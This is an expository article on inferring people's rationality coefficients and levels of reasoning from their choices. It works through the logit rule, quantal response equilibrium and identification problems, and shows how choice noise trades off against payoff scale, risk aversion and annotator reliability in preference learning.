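# Inferring how rational people are from their behaviour, and why the answer is often not identifiable

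## What a rationality coefficient and a level of reasoning are

A rationality coefficient measures how reliably a person picks better options over worse ones. A level of reasoning is how many steps ahead a person thinks about what other people will do. Economists, psychologists and researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence estimate both from behaviour. They record what people chose, write down what each option was worth, and look for the values that would have made those choices likely. The estimates help them predict what drivers, bidders or shoppers will do next. Some researchers also assume a coefficient and use it to infer what a person wants from what the person does.

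The inference is hard because different combinations of coefficient, level and goals can predict the same behaviour. Suppose a driver takes the slower of two roads. She may have chosen carelessly, she may like the view, or she may have expected everybody else to take the other road. We may never learn which explanation is right, even if we watch her make the same trip a hundred times. In econometrics, the problem of identification is the question of what we could learn from the data, even in principle.

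### The logit choice rule

Most of this work starts from one formula, the logit choice rule. For a person who faces several options with known payoffs, the probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(β × payoff of a) ÷ the sum of exp(β × payoff) over all the options,

where β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the person picks at random. As β grows without limit, the probability of the best option approaches 1. With only two options the formula depends on nothing but the gap between their payoffs:

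P(better option) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × gap)).

When the payoffs of two options differ by 1, a person with β = 0 chooses the better option 50 per cent of the time, a person with β = 1 about 73 per cent, and a person with β = 3 about 95 per cent. A gap of 3 at β = 1 also gives 95 per cent, because the formula depends only on the product of β and the gap. So β has a definite value only once the units of payoff are fixed. The formula also makes errors rarer when the gap is larger. A person with β = 1 picks the worse option 27 per cent of the time when the gap is 1 and 5 per cent when it is 3. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, call these cost-proportional errors.

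The rule has several names. Economists usually write λ for the coefficient and call it precision. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probabilities of a particle's energy states at a given temperature. *A Predictive Theory of Games* (Wolpert, 2018) works out the parallel, in which payoffs take the place of energies and the temperature is 1/β. The rule is therefore also called "Boltzmann rationality", and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning. Programmers call the formula softmax.

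*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces its origins to the psychologists Louis Thurstone, in the 1920s, and Duncan Luce, in 1959. They studied experiments in which people judged which of two lights or two sounds was stronger, and made more errors when the difference was smaller. In Luce's simplest rule, the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total intensity, so with payoffs of 1 and 2 the better option is chosen with a probability of 67 per cent. This rule fails when payoffs are negative. It also responds to changes that ought not to matter. Adding 10 to both payoffs lowers the probability to 52 per cent, although the gap is still 1. Taking the exponential of each payoff first, as the logit rule does, fixes both problems. The economist Daniel McFadden applied the logit rule to everyday decisions such as the choice of a commuting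 route, and economists began applying it to games in the 1990s.

### Mistakes, or reasons the observer cannot see

The logit rule follows from two different accounts of how a person chooses. In one, the person makes no mistakes. Each option has a payoff that the observer knows about and a hidden component that varies from occasion to occasion, and the person always takes the option with the highest total. If the hidden components are ε₁/β and ε₂/β, the person chooses option 1 whenever ε₂ − ε₁ is smaller than β times the payoff gap. When the ε's are independent draws from the double exponential distribution, their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the choice probabilities exactly match the logit rule. When they are draws from the normal distribution, the result is a similar rule called probit. Economists call these random-utility models. In them, β measures how small the hidden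 components are compared with the known payoffs, so an observer who learned more about a commuter's reasons would estimate a higher β for the same commuter.

In the other story the person really does err, because attention and thought take effort. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) uses a version in which a person starts from default habits and is penalised for departing from them. The person maximises expected payoff minus 1/β times the distance between the final choice probabilities and the default ones. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the default is to pick at random, the solution is again the logit rule. A larger β reduces the penalty for departing from habit, so β represents how much thinking the person can do.

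Both stories lead to the same formula, so we cannot tell from choice frequencies alone which of them is true. According to Goeree and colleagues, economists more commonly think in terms of unobserved variables. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the commuter, because she would have been better off on the fast train if she took the slow one by mistake, but not if she took it to sit with a friend.

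Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list random-utility models as an alternative to Boltzmann rationality, though the two coincide when the disturbances are double exponential. Their more serious objection is that neither kind of noise accounts for systematic error. The logit rule makes the best option the most probable choice at any β above zero. No value of the coefficient can therefore describe someone who picks the worse option most of the time because of how a question is worded.

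### Levels of reasoning

In a game, the payoff of an option depends on what the other players do, so a player needs beliefs about them as well as a way of choosing. The standard solution, Nash equilibrium, is a combination of strategies in which each player does as well as possible given the others' strategies. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, separate it into two assumptions, that players choose perfectly given their beliefs and that their beliefs about one another are correct. The second is a strong assumption for people playing a game for the first time.

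Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, studied a game that shows what might replace it. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, say two thirds. The only Nash equilibrium is for everybody to name 0. Nagel instead described players by how far they carry a chain of thought:

- A level-0 player does not think about the others. He names 50, or picks at random, which averages 50.
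- A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and names two thirds of it, about 33.
- A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and names two thirds of 33, about 22.

Each further level multiplies the guess by two thirds, so the guesses approach 0 without reaching it. Players above level 0 choose perfectly given their beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong because each player assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below them.

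The predicted choice at every higher level depends on what level-0 players are assumed to do. If level-0 players averaged 60, a level-1 player would name 40. Crawford and colleagues report that most applications assume level-0 players choose uniformly at random, but that researchers change this where another assumption seems more natural. In games with labelled options, level-0 players may favour the one with the most eye-catching label, and in games with messages, they may tell the truth and believe what they are told.

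In the simpler level-k model, each player holds the odd belief that all the others reason at the same level. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004), a player who does k steps of thinking instead believes that the others are spread over steps 0 to k − 1, in the true relative proportions of those steps, and overlooks anyone who does k or more. The proportions come from a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average number of steps. If that average is 1, steps 0 and 1 are equally common, so a step-2 player in the guessing game expects half the others to guess 50 on average and half to guess 33. He therefore guesses two thirds of 41.7, about 28, while Nagel's level-2 player guesses 22. As k rises, players' beliefs become more accurate in the cognitive hierarchy model, because they overlook fewer people, but less accurate in the level-k model, where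 a level-5 player expects everyone else to be at level 4.

### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, kept the assumption that players have correct beliefs but dropped the assumption that they always choose the best action. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player chooses noisily, usually by the logit rule, and has beliefs that match how the others actually choose. They proved that such an equilibrium always exists and that, with logit errors, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise vanishes.

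A small game with payoffs from Goeree and colleagues illustrates this. Two players each decide whether to insist or yield. If exactly one of them yields, that player earns 2 and the other earns 6. Otherwise both earn nothing. Let p be the probability that the other player yields. Insisting then earns 6p on average, and yielding earns 2(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.25, the only Nash equilibrium in which both players yield with the same probability.

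If both players choose by the logit rule with β = 0.4, the QRE is the value of p at which each player yields as often as the other expects. A player who believes p is 50 per cent expects 3 from insisting and 1 from yielding, so she yields 31 per cent of the time, and 50 per cent cannot be a correct belief. A player who believes p is 31 per cent yields 45 per cent of the time, which rules out 31 per cent as well. A player who believes p is 39 per cent yields 39 per cent of the time, so the QRE is 39 per cent.

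The trial values on the way there also describe players. A noisy level-1 player yields 31 per cent of the time, and a noisy level-2 player who judges the noise of level 1 correctly yields 45 per cent of the time. *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1994) proposed a model with both noise and levels a year before the QRE paper appeared. Wright and Leyton-Brown call it quantal level-k. It has separate coefficients for level 1 and level 2, and a third for the β that level-2 players attribute to the players below them, which may be wrong. Stahl and Wilson took a low value of this third coefficient as a sign that level-2 players allow for some level-0 players among their opponents, so even in the model's definition, a noise parameter can represent a belief about how deeply opponents reason.

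The table sets out which assumption each model relaxes, with its prediction for the game of insisting and yielding.

| Model | Perfect choice | Correct beliefs | Probability of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | kept | kept | 25% |
| QRE | relaxed | kept | 39% at β = 0.4 |
| Level-k | kept above level 0 | relaxed | level 1: 0%; level 2: 100% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | kept above step 0 | relaxed | step 1: 0%; step 2 depends on the mixture |
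| Quantal level-k | relaxed | relaxed | level 1: 31%; level 2: 45%, at β = 0.4 throughout |

Researchers usually add errors to the level-k model too when they fit it to data, since real players seldom follow any level exactly. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a version in which a player departs from the best response with a fixed probability, regardless of how much payoff the player loses by doing so.

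### Likelihood and identification

Researchers estimate parameters from choices using the likelihood, which is the probability that a model with given parameter values assigns to the observed data. For example, a person might face ten choices, each with a payoff gap of 1, and take the better option eight times. At β = 1, the probability of that exact sequence of choices is 0.73⁸ × 0.27², or about 0.0059. It is 0.0010 at β = 0 and 0.0015 at β = 3. The likelihood peaks near β = 1.39, the maximum-likelihood estimate, where the logit rule gives the better option a probability of 80 per cent.

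The likelihood is a product of probabilities, so it is zero if the data include even one choice that has zero probability under the model, however well the model fits the other choices. Camerer and colleagues point out that random play at step 0 removes this problem, because every option then has some chance of being chosen.

Any such estimate is uncertain, though collecting more data usually reduces the uncertainty. Identification concerns the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data. In his lecture notes *Identification*, Schrimpf (2025) asks whether we could learn the true value of the parameter if we knew the true distribution of the data. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give the usual formal version, in which a parameter is identifiable if no two of its values lead to the same distribution. Under the logit rule with a payoff gap known to be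 1, β is identifiable because each choice probability corresponds to exactly one β.

The level of reasoning is not always identifiable. If the winning number in the guessing game is the average itself, rather than a fraction of it, level 0 names 50 and so does every higher level. This version goes back to John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market with a newspaper beauty contest, and Nagel observed that it cannot distinguish one step of reasoning from another. The levels are then observationally equivalent, a term that *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), a paper on learning preferences from comparisons, applies to models that give the same distribution of answers to every question in a given set. The equivalence depends on the set, because the levels give different answers when players are asked for two thirds of the average.

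Partial identification lies between these cases. The data and the assumptions confine a parameter to a set of values but do not single one out. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines this identified set as smaller than the range of logical possibilities but larger than a single point. The two-player guessing game is an example. Two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower number, so 0 is the best choice against a random opponent, and in the cognitive hierarchy everybody who thinks at least one step names it. If a player names 0 every time, we can infer that she is at step 1 or above, but we cannot narrow down her level any further from her choices in this game.

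A parameter is weakly identified if different values lead to different distributions, but the distributions are so similar that no realistic sample separates them. *Weak Identification in Discrete Choice Models* (2020) treats the case in which the function that the estimator optimises is nearly flat in the parameter. This problem arises when β is high. With a payoff gap of 1, a person with β = 6 chooses the better option 99.75 per cent of the time, and a person with β = 8 does so 99.97 per cent of the time. The probability of making 100 choices without an error is 78 per cent for β = 6 and 97 per cent for β = 8, so an error-free run is only weak evidence about which person made it. A smaller payoff gap would help more than a somewhat longer run. With a gap of 0.25, the two people choose the better option 82 and 88 per cent of the time, and a few hundred choices are enough to separate them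 fairly well.

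## Why choices fix only the product of payoff size and rationality

We can tell a person with β = 6 from a person with β = 8 only if we know how large the payoff gaps are. Researchers know the gaps in a laboratory experiment where they set the payoffs themselves. When they watch somebody choose between flats or films, the payoffs are unknown, so no amount of data is enough to find β.

### The symmetry

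The logit rule uses payoffs only after multiplying them by β. If we multiply every payoff by a positive number c and divide β by c, the product stays the same:

(β ÷ c) × (c × payoff) = β × payoff.

Every exponential in the formula stays the same, so every choice probability does too. Adding the same number to all the payoffs also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

Suppose one person values three flats at 0, 1 and 3 and has β = 1. She chooses them with probabilities of about 4, 11 and 84 per cent. Another person, who values the same flats at 0, 10 and 30 and has β = 0.1, chooses them with exactly the same probabilities. The first person is more careful and has less at stake, but we cannot tell the two apart by watching them choose flats.

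We can still learn the ratios of each person's payoff gaps from their choices, though not the gaps' absolute sizes. The log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities, equal β times the payoff gap. For both people, the log-odds are 1 for the middle flat against the worst and 3 for the best against the worst, so the payoff gap between the best and worst flats is three times the gap between the middle and worst.

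Observing more choices does not separate payoff size from rationality. For the person who took the better option eight times out of ten, a payoff gap of 10 with β = 0.139 gives the same likelihood as a gap of 1 with β = 1.39. A thousand choices would give a more precise estimate of the product but still would not determine its two factors. Adding new options does not help either, because each one has its own unknown payoff.

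The same symmetry holds in games, as Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) point out in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*. In the game of insisting and yielding, 39 per cent yield at equilibrium whether the payoffs are 2 and 6 with β = 0.4 or 20 and 60 with β = 0.04.

The same symmetry appears in models that don't use the logit rule. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. In its model, the value of each reply follows a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. Multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number doesn't change which of two values is larger, so every preference probability stays the same.

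### Outside facts that set the scale

To separate β from the payoffs, researchers must fix the scale of payoffs, either by convention or with outside information. This is called a normalisation. The most common outside information is an amount of money. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher pays participants and treats the payment as the payoff. This assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the participant and that nothing else about the options matters to her.

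Money can also set the scale for things that have no price. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) consider a grid operator that pays households to change when they use electricity. To find the cheapest plan overall, the operator has to add up the inconvenience to different households, so it needs to measure each household's inconvenience in the same unit. For most of the paper they assume that β is known, but in an appendix they outline a two-step way to estimate it.

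- The operator asks a household to choose between schedules that carry the same payment. Suppose it prefers washing in the evening to washing at night 77 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 1.2, so β times the extra cost of washing at night is 1.2.
- The operator then offers one schedule with two different payments, a dollar apart. The inconvenience is the same on both sides and cancels, so the log-odds equal β times one dollar. If the household takes the higher payment 60 per cent of the time, β is about 0.41 per dollar.

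Dividing 1.2 by 0.41 puts the extra cost of washing at night at about 3 dollars.

The second step is the weak point, because hardly anyone would turn down an extra dollar for an identical schedule. If the household took the higher payment 99 times out of 100, the estimates would be 4.6 for β and 26 cents for the cost of washing at night. The method assumes that people err as often over an obvious dollar as over a laundry schedule. Landolt and colleagues note that any pair of schedules would work in principle, and that they use identical ones to simplify the analysis. It might be safer to offer a dollar more for washing at night and measure how far the preference for the evening falls. At β = 0.41, it would fall from 77 to 69 per cent. The paper's error bound also grows as β gets smaller, so the operator has to ask careless households more questions to learn their costs as accurately.

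A researcher could instead estimate β on a task whose reward she has chosen, such as a game scored in points, and then use that β on a task where the reward is unknown. This calibration assumes that the person takes equal care in both tasks. It also requires the scale she was trying to find, because the β from the game is per point. To use it in a kitchen, she must know how many points a tidy worktop is worth to the person. Calibration works when the known reward is also part of the task of interest, as the payment is in the electricity example.

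Anchor questions ask about one option at a time and compare it with a fixed standard. Fang and colleagues use two standards, a low bar and a high bar, and record whether each reply clears them. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the probabilities of clearing the low and the high bar. Then

spread = (high bar − low bar) ÷ (z₁ − z₂), and mean = low bar + spread × z₁.

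Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. A reply that clears the low bar 84 per cent of the time and the high bar 50 per cent of the time has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If it cleared the low bar only 69 per cent of the time, and the high bar still 50 per cent, its mean would still be 1 but its spread would be 2. A single bar at 0 would not be enough to fix the mean and spread, because doubling both for every reply would change neither the share of replies that clear the bar nor any preference between replies.

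The two bars also set the unit. If we relabelled them 0 and 10, every mean and every spread would be ten times as large. Fang and colleagues used scores from another reward model or from a language model acting as judge, rather than asking people whether replies cleared the bars. They placed the bars at chosen quantiles of those scores. Their proof requires the anchor labels and the human preferences to come from the same underlying values. That assumption would fail if the scores reflected different values from those of the human raters. The spread in their model differs from one reply to the next, so it describes how much people's reactions to a reply vary rather than how careless any one person is.

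### Conventions that set the scale

Without an outside fact, researchers often fix the scale by convention. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) aim to adapt a text generator to a user who cares about several qualities, such as accuracy and brevity. They assume that the user gives each quality a non-negative weight and that the weights sum to one. The user's choices between pairs of texts reveal only β times each weight. Because the weights sum to one, these products sum to β, and dividing each one by β gives the weights.

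This works only if the texts differ in enough ways. If every gain in accuracy came with an equal loss of brevity, the choices would determine only the difference between the two products, not their sum. Shen and colleagues use 29 qualities for summaries of radiology reports and show that each comparison can provide information about at most one new direction among the weights. Ten or 25 comparisons therefore leave some directions undetermined, and the estimate along those directions depends on the researchers' prior assumptions about the weights.

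Other researchers fix the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Both conventions fit the data equally well, but they can lead to different conclusions about who is more rational. In the made-up example below, Ana cares about three qualities and Ben about only one.

| | β × weights | β if the weights sum to 1 | β if the weights have length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.36 |
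| Ben | 1.8, 0, 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Ana has the higher coefficient under one convention and Ben under the other, although their behaviour has not changed. A convention is harmless when we want to predict one person's choices or find the option she likes best. But it does not measure rationality, and we cannot use it to rank how rational people are when they want different things.

### Estimating payoffs and β together in a game

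Virk and colleagues work out exactly what a fixed length achieves in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They assume that play is a quantal response equilibrium in which both players have the same temperature, τ = 1/β. The payoff of each combination of actions is a weighted sum of known features, and the researcher has to find the weights, θ.

The equilibrium conditions look hard to solve because they contain exponentials. Dividing the probability of an action by the probability of a reference action cancels the denominator of the logit rule, and taking the logarithm then removes the exponentials:

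log(probability of action a ÷ probability of reference action) = β × (expected payoff of a − expected payoff of reference action).

The expected payoffs depend on how often the opponent takes each action, which the researcher can count. If one player has m actions and the other has n, this leaves m + n − 2 linear equations in the unknown products of β and θ. Virk and colleagues write these equations as Xθ = τy, where X contains the differences in features, averaged over the opponent's play, and y contains the log-ratios.

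A penalty kick makes a small example. Let θ₁ be the value to the kicker of shooting left when the goalkeeper dives right, and θ₂ the value of shooting right when the goalkeeper dives left. A shot to the side where the goalkeeper dives is worth nothing. Suppose the kicker shoots left 45.2 per cent of the time and the goalkeeper dives left 64.9 per cent of the time (both from the kicker's point of view). The equations are

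kicker: log(0.452 ÷ 0.548) = −0.193 = β × (0.351 × θ₁ − 0.649 × θ₂)

goalkeeper: log(0.649 ÷ 0.351) = 0.615 = β × (0.452 × θ₁ − 0.548 × θ₂).

The equations have a single solution, β × θ₁ = 5 and β × θ₂ = 3. An open goal on the left is therefore worth five thirds as much as an open goal on the right. If θ has length 1, β is 5.83 and the two values are 0.86 and 0.51. If θ has length 10, β is 0.583 and the values are 8.6 and 5.1.

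Virk and colleagues prove that, when the length of θ is known, θ and τ are jointly identifiable if and only if two conditions hold. The matrix X must have full column rank, which means that any change in θ changes at least one expected payoff gap. Play must also be non-uniform, so that at least one action is more common than another. The penalty kick fails both conditions when the two sides are equally valuable. Kicker and goalkeeper then choose each side half the time at every β. We could infer that θ₁ equals θ₂, but not how reliably the players choose, even if we knew the length of θ.

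The two conditions overlap, because if X has full column rank and θ is not zero, some expected payoffs differ and play cannot be uniform at any finite temperature. The condition on uniform play is more useful as a warning about samples. When play is nearly uniform, the log-ratios are close to zero and sampling error dominates their estimates. Accordingly, Virk and colleagues' bound on the error in τ contains a term that grows with the square of τ.

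Their estimator first counts how often the players take each action and uses least squares to estimate θ/τ, the only quantity that can be inferred from play. It then divides the known length of θ by the length of this estimate to get τ, and multiplies the estimate by τ to get θ. The errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving them takes four times as many observations. When X lacks full rank, the method yields a set of possible values instead of a single estimate, and the guarantee for that set requires an upper limit on τ.

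Virk and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated games with ten actions per player, a true temperature of 2 and a θ of length 1. With 10,000 observations, the average error in θ was 0.12. A standard method had an error of 0.14 when given the correct temperature, 0.50 when given a temperature of 1, and 1.04 when given a temperature of 4. The last two errors are almost exactly what we would expect from the symmetry. Halving the temperature halves the estimated θ, which gives an error of 0.5 when the true length is 1, and doubling the temperature doubles the estimate, which gives an error of 1. Virk and colleagues present the comparison as evidence that the temperature has to be estimated. However, they gave their own method the true length of θ, so the experiment compares a method given a correct outside fact with one given an incorrect outside fact.

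They also found that if the assumed length of θ is wrong, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same ratio, but the direction of θ, meaning the relative importance of the features, stays correct. In simulations with a true length of 5, they varied the assumed length from a tenth of that value to ten times it. The estimated temperature changed in proportion, and the error in direction stayed low. The simulated players all followed the model, so these results show that the algebra and the estimator work but don't show whether people in real contests behave this way.

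### Several people who share one reward

If several people judge the same items and have the same payoffs, we can compare their rationality coefficients, β. Suppose Carla prefers film A to film B 88 per cent of the time and Dan does so 73 per cent of the time. Carla's log-odds are about 2 and Dan's are about 1. Each is that person's β times the same payoff gap, so the gap cancels when we divide them, and Carla's β is twice Dan's. The choices identify this ratio but not the common scale of the coefficients, because making every payoff ten times as large and both coefficients ten times as small would leave the log-odds unchanged.

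We can work out the ratio of Carla's rationality to Dan's only if they judged the same pair of films, or pairs whose payoff gaps we can relate through other people's answers. If Carla compares only A with B and Dan compares only B with C, we cannot work it out, because the two gaps may differ by any amount.

We can partly test whether Carla and Dan share a reward. If Carla's log-odds are 2 for one pair of films and 1 for another, Dan's must have the same ratio, such as 1 and 0.5. Log-odds of 1 and 1 would show that his relative preferences differ from hers. But if Dan is just as rational as Carla and has the same tastes, but cares half as much about films, he will pass the test and look half as rational. We therefore have to assume that they care equally about films, as well as that they have the same tastes.

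*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to crowdsourcing workers, who are paid to compare items and do not always try hard. Each item has a reward, and each worker has a coefficient between −1 and 1. A worker at 0 answers at random, and a worker at −1 is an adversary who tends to pick the worse item. The paper fixes the scale by shifting the rewards to have mean zero, rescaling them to have root mean square one, and adjusting the coefficients to match. It calls a worker at 1 a perfect annotator, but this worker still picks the worse of two items 27 per cent of the time when their rewards differ by 1.

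If coefficients can be negative, reversing the sign of every reward and every coefficient leaves each product the same. Adjusting the average and the root mean square does not prevent this, because reversing the rewards changes neither. Suppose 80 per cent of workers say that the person in photograph A is older than the person in photograph B. Either most workers are honest and A is older, or most are adversaries and B is older. To decide between these, the researcher has to assume that most answers are honest or include some questions with known answers. Crowd-BT, an older method, needs such questions to get started, while Shejole and colleagues designed their method to work without them. In their main simulations they drew coefficients uniformly from −1 to 1, so adversaries were about as common as honest workers. The likelihood of such data is the same whichever group is taken to be honest,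 so the direction of the ranking must come from the algorithm's starting values or its prior assumptions.

Estimating each worker's reliability at first improved accuracy only slightly on real data. In a dataset of 250,000 comparisons of faces by age, made by some 4,000 workers, a model that treated all workers alike put 79.0 per cent of pairs in the right order, against 79.2 per cent for the model with a coefficient for each worker. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy questions, which left less variation in reliability for the model to use. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers until they made up 44 per cent of the workers, accuracy fell sharply for the model that treated everyone alike, and much less for the models with worker coefficients. On a smaller set of comparisons of reading difficulty, Crowd-BT did best with 70.0 per cent, against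 69.6 per cent for the new method and 68.0 per cent for the model without coefficients.

### Comparing coefficients between studies

Only the product of β and payoff is meaningful by itself, so the unit of β is one divided by the unit of payoff. A β of 2 with payoffs in dollars is equivalent to a β of 0.02 with payoffs in cents. If one study records payoffs in dollars and another in points worth a cent each, identical participants will appear a hundred times more rational in the dollar study.

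Converting the units solves this only when an exchange rate exists. There is none between dollars and the satisfaction of living in a particular flat, or between a list of weights that sums to one and a list whose Euclidean length is one. Rescaling rewards to a standard spread doesn't solve it either, because the unit then depends on which items were in the study. Suppose three items have rewards of −1, 0 and 1, and the researcher adds two more with rewards of −5 and 5. The root mean square rises from 0.82 to 3.2, so after rescaling, every worker's coefficient is about four times as large, although all of them judge the original items exactly as they did before.

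Even when payoffs are measured in the same currency, a higher β need not mean more reliable choices. A person with β = 2 per dollar picks the better of two options that differ by 10 cents 55 per cent of the time, while a person with β = 0.2 per dollar picks the better of two that differ by 10 dollars 88 per cent of the time. β is also lower in a study that leaves out more of what people care about. Studies are easier to compare when they report how often people chose the better option at a stated difference in payoff.

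## Why choice noise is hard to separate from risk attitude and learning rate

Paying people in money fixes the scale of payoffs only if each extra dollar is worth the same to them. Most people value the second thousand dollars less than the first, so a researcher studying risky choices has to estimate both β and how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls. In experiments on learning, she has to estimate both β and how fast people learn. Neither of these additional parameters trades off exactly against β, as the size of the payoffs does, but the few hundred choices that one person will sit through often identify them only weakly.

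### How risk aversion trades off against β

Economists often write the utility of an amount of money x as

u(x) = x^(1 − r) ÷ (1 − r), or log x when r = 1,

where r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At r = 0 every dollar counts the same, and as r rises, extra dollars count for less and less. The value of a lottery is its expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Adding logit noise means putting expected utilities into the logit rule as payoffs.

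*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) considers a choice between 5 dollars for sure and a gamble that pays 60 dollars with 10 per cent probability and 1 dollar otherwise. The gamble pays 6.90 dollars on average. People whose risk aversion r is below 0.19 prefer the gamble, and those above 0.19 prefer the sure 5 dollars.

Suppose a person takes the gamble one time in three. The log-odds of choosing the sure amount are then 0.70, and β times the gap in expected utility must equal that number. The gap depends on r, so every value of r above 0.19 has a β that fits. The last column of the table shows what a person with each of these pairs of r and β would do if the sure amount were 3 dollars.

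| r | Utility gap in favour of 5 dollars | β that fits | Chance of the gamble against 3 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.62 | 48% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 3.12 | 33% |

The second question can separate these people, though repeating the first never would. Even if we knew the one-in-three figure exactly, we would need to ask the second question about 130 times to tell r = 0.5 from r = 2 reliably, and more than 2,000 times to tell r = 2 from r = 5.

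### More risk-averse, yet more likely to gamble

Fixing β, for example by assuming that everybody has the same one, does not solve the problem. At β = 1, a person with r = 0 takes the gamble 87 per cent of the time. The figure falls to 22 per cent at r = 0.75, then rises to 33 per cent at r = 2 and 44 per cent at r = 5. A person with r = 0.32 also takes the gamble 33 per cent of the time, so this frequency fits both a mildly and a strongly risk-averse person.

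This happens because the unit of utility changes with r. The utilities of 1 dollar and 60 dollars differ by 59 at r = 0, by 0.98 at r = 2 and by 0.25 at r = 5. With β fixed, the noise stays the same size while this gap shrinks, so the probability of choosing each option moves back towards 50%.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens with every pair of lotteries where less risk-averse people prefer one and more risk-averse people prefer the other. For prizes above 1, the utilities of both lotteries approach zero as r grows, so the gap between them does too. Since the safer lottery has the higher utility at some value of r, its advantage must shrink again at higher values. The argument applies to any independent errors added to the utilities, not just logit errors, and to the other common utility function, which has constant absolute risk aversion.

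They also show that the turning point falls as the prizes grow. In the example, recording the prizes in cents lowers it from r = 0.75 to about 0.34, even though the lotteries are the same.

Turning points this low matter in practice. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed an experiment in which 253 Danes chose between lotteries. One question offered equal chances of 4,500 and 50 kroner, or equal chances of 2,500 and 1,000, and its turning point is r = 0.49. For the whole sample, they estimated r to be 0.66 using a model with noise on expected utility, and 0.75 using a model without the flaw. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, respectively. The same flaw affects models of patience, but there the flawed and unflawed models gave nearly identical estimates.

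Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, had already found the problem in lotteries with three possible prizes and the same average. He also estimated risk aversion r and β separately for each of 53 people in an experiment by John Hey, where each person made 500 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to 150 pounds. The logarithm of β rose almost in a straight line with r, with a slope of 4.24, so an increase of 1 in r went with a β about 69 times as large.

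Most of the variation in β seems to offset differences between people in the unit of utility, so it does not show that cautious people choose far more carefully. Multiplying each person's utility by 69 to the power r makes an extra pound worth one unit to everybody at 69 pounds, which is near the middle of the range of prizes. The estimates of β therefore look much as they would if everybody made errors of a similar size in pounds.

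### Remedies and their costs

Wilcox's remedy, contextual utility, divides the gap in expected utility by the difference in utility between the best and the worst prize in the pair:

log-odds of the safer lottery = β × (expected utility of safer − expected utility of riskier) ÷ (u(best prize) − u(worst prize)).

In the example, the ratio rises with r, from 0.08 at r = 0.5 to 0.29 at r = 1, 0.71 at r = 2 and 0.90 at r = 5, so a more risk-averse person is always more likely to take the sure amount. Wilcox took the idea from experiments on hearing, in which people confused the same tones more often when the researcher presented a wider range of tones.

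He tested contextual utility on choices by 80 people between lotteries with prizes of 0, 10, 20 and 30 pounds. He fitted several models to two sets of questions in which the worst prize was nothing, then used them to predict choices in a third set, in which the worst prize was 10 pounds. This was a demanding test, because people chose the safer lottery 76 per cent of the time in the first two sets but mostly chose the riskier one in the third. Contextual utility predicted best, and changing the model of errors improved these predictions more than changing the model of preferences. Replacing ordinary logit noise with contextual utility raised the log-likelihood of the new choices by up to 113 points, while replacing expected utility with a theory in which people also distort probabilities raised it by at most 21.

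The drawback is that β now refers to a share of the range on offer rather than to utility itself. With the utility function above, multiplying every prize by ten leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the model rules out people taking more care when more is at stake. Adding a large but very unlikely prize to one lottery widens the range and makes the choice noisier. The guarantee also fails once a pair involves more than three different prizes, as Apesteguia and Ballester point out.

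Their own remedy is to put the noise on the preference parameter. In this random parameter model, a person's risk aversion varies from one choice to the next, and each time she takes whichever lottery is best at that moment. With logistic noise, the probability of taking the gamble in the example is

P(gamble) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × (r − 0.19))),

where r is her typical risk aversion. This probability always falls as r rises. But the model ignores how much better one lottery is than the other, so it gives up the property that costly errors are rarer. It also gives zero probability to a choice that no level of risk aversion would justify, such as taking 2,000 kroner when 4,000 are on offer for certain. People do occasionally make such choices, so researchers add a further parameter for the chance of a slip, and with few choices per person it is hard to tell slips from noise in r.

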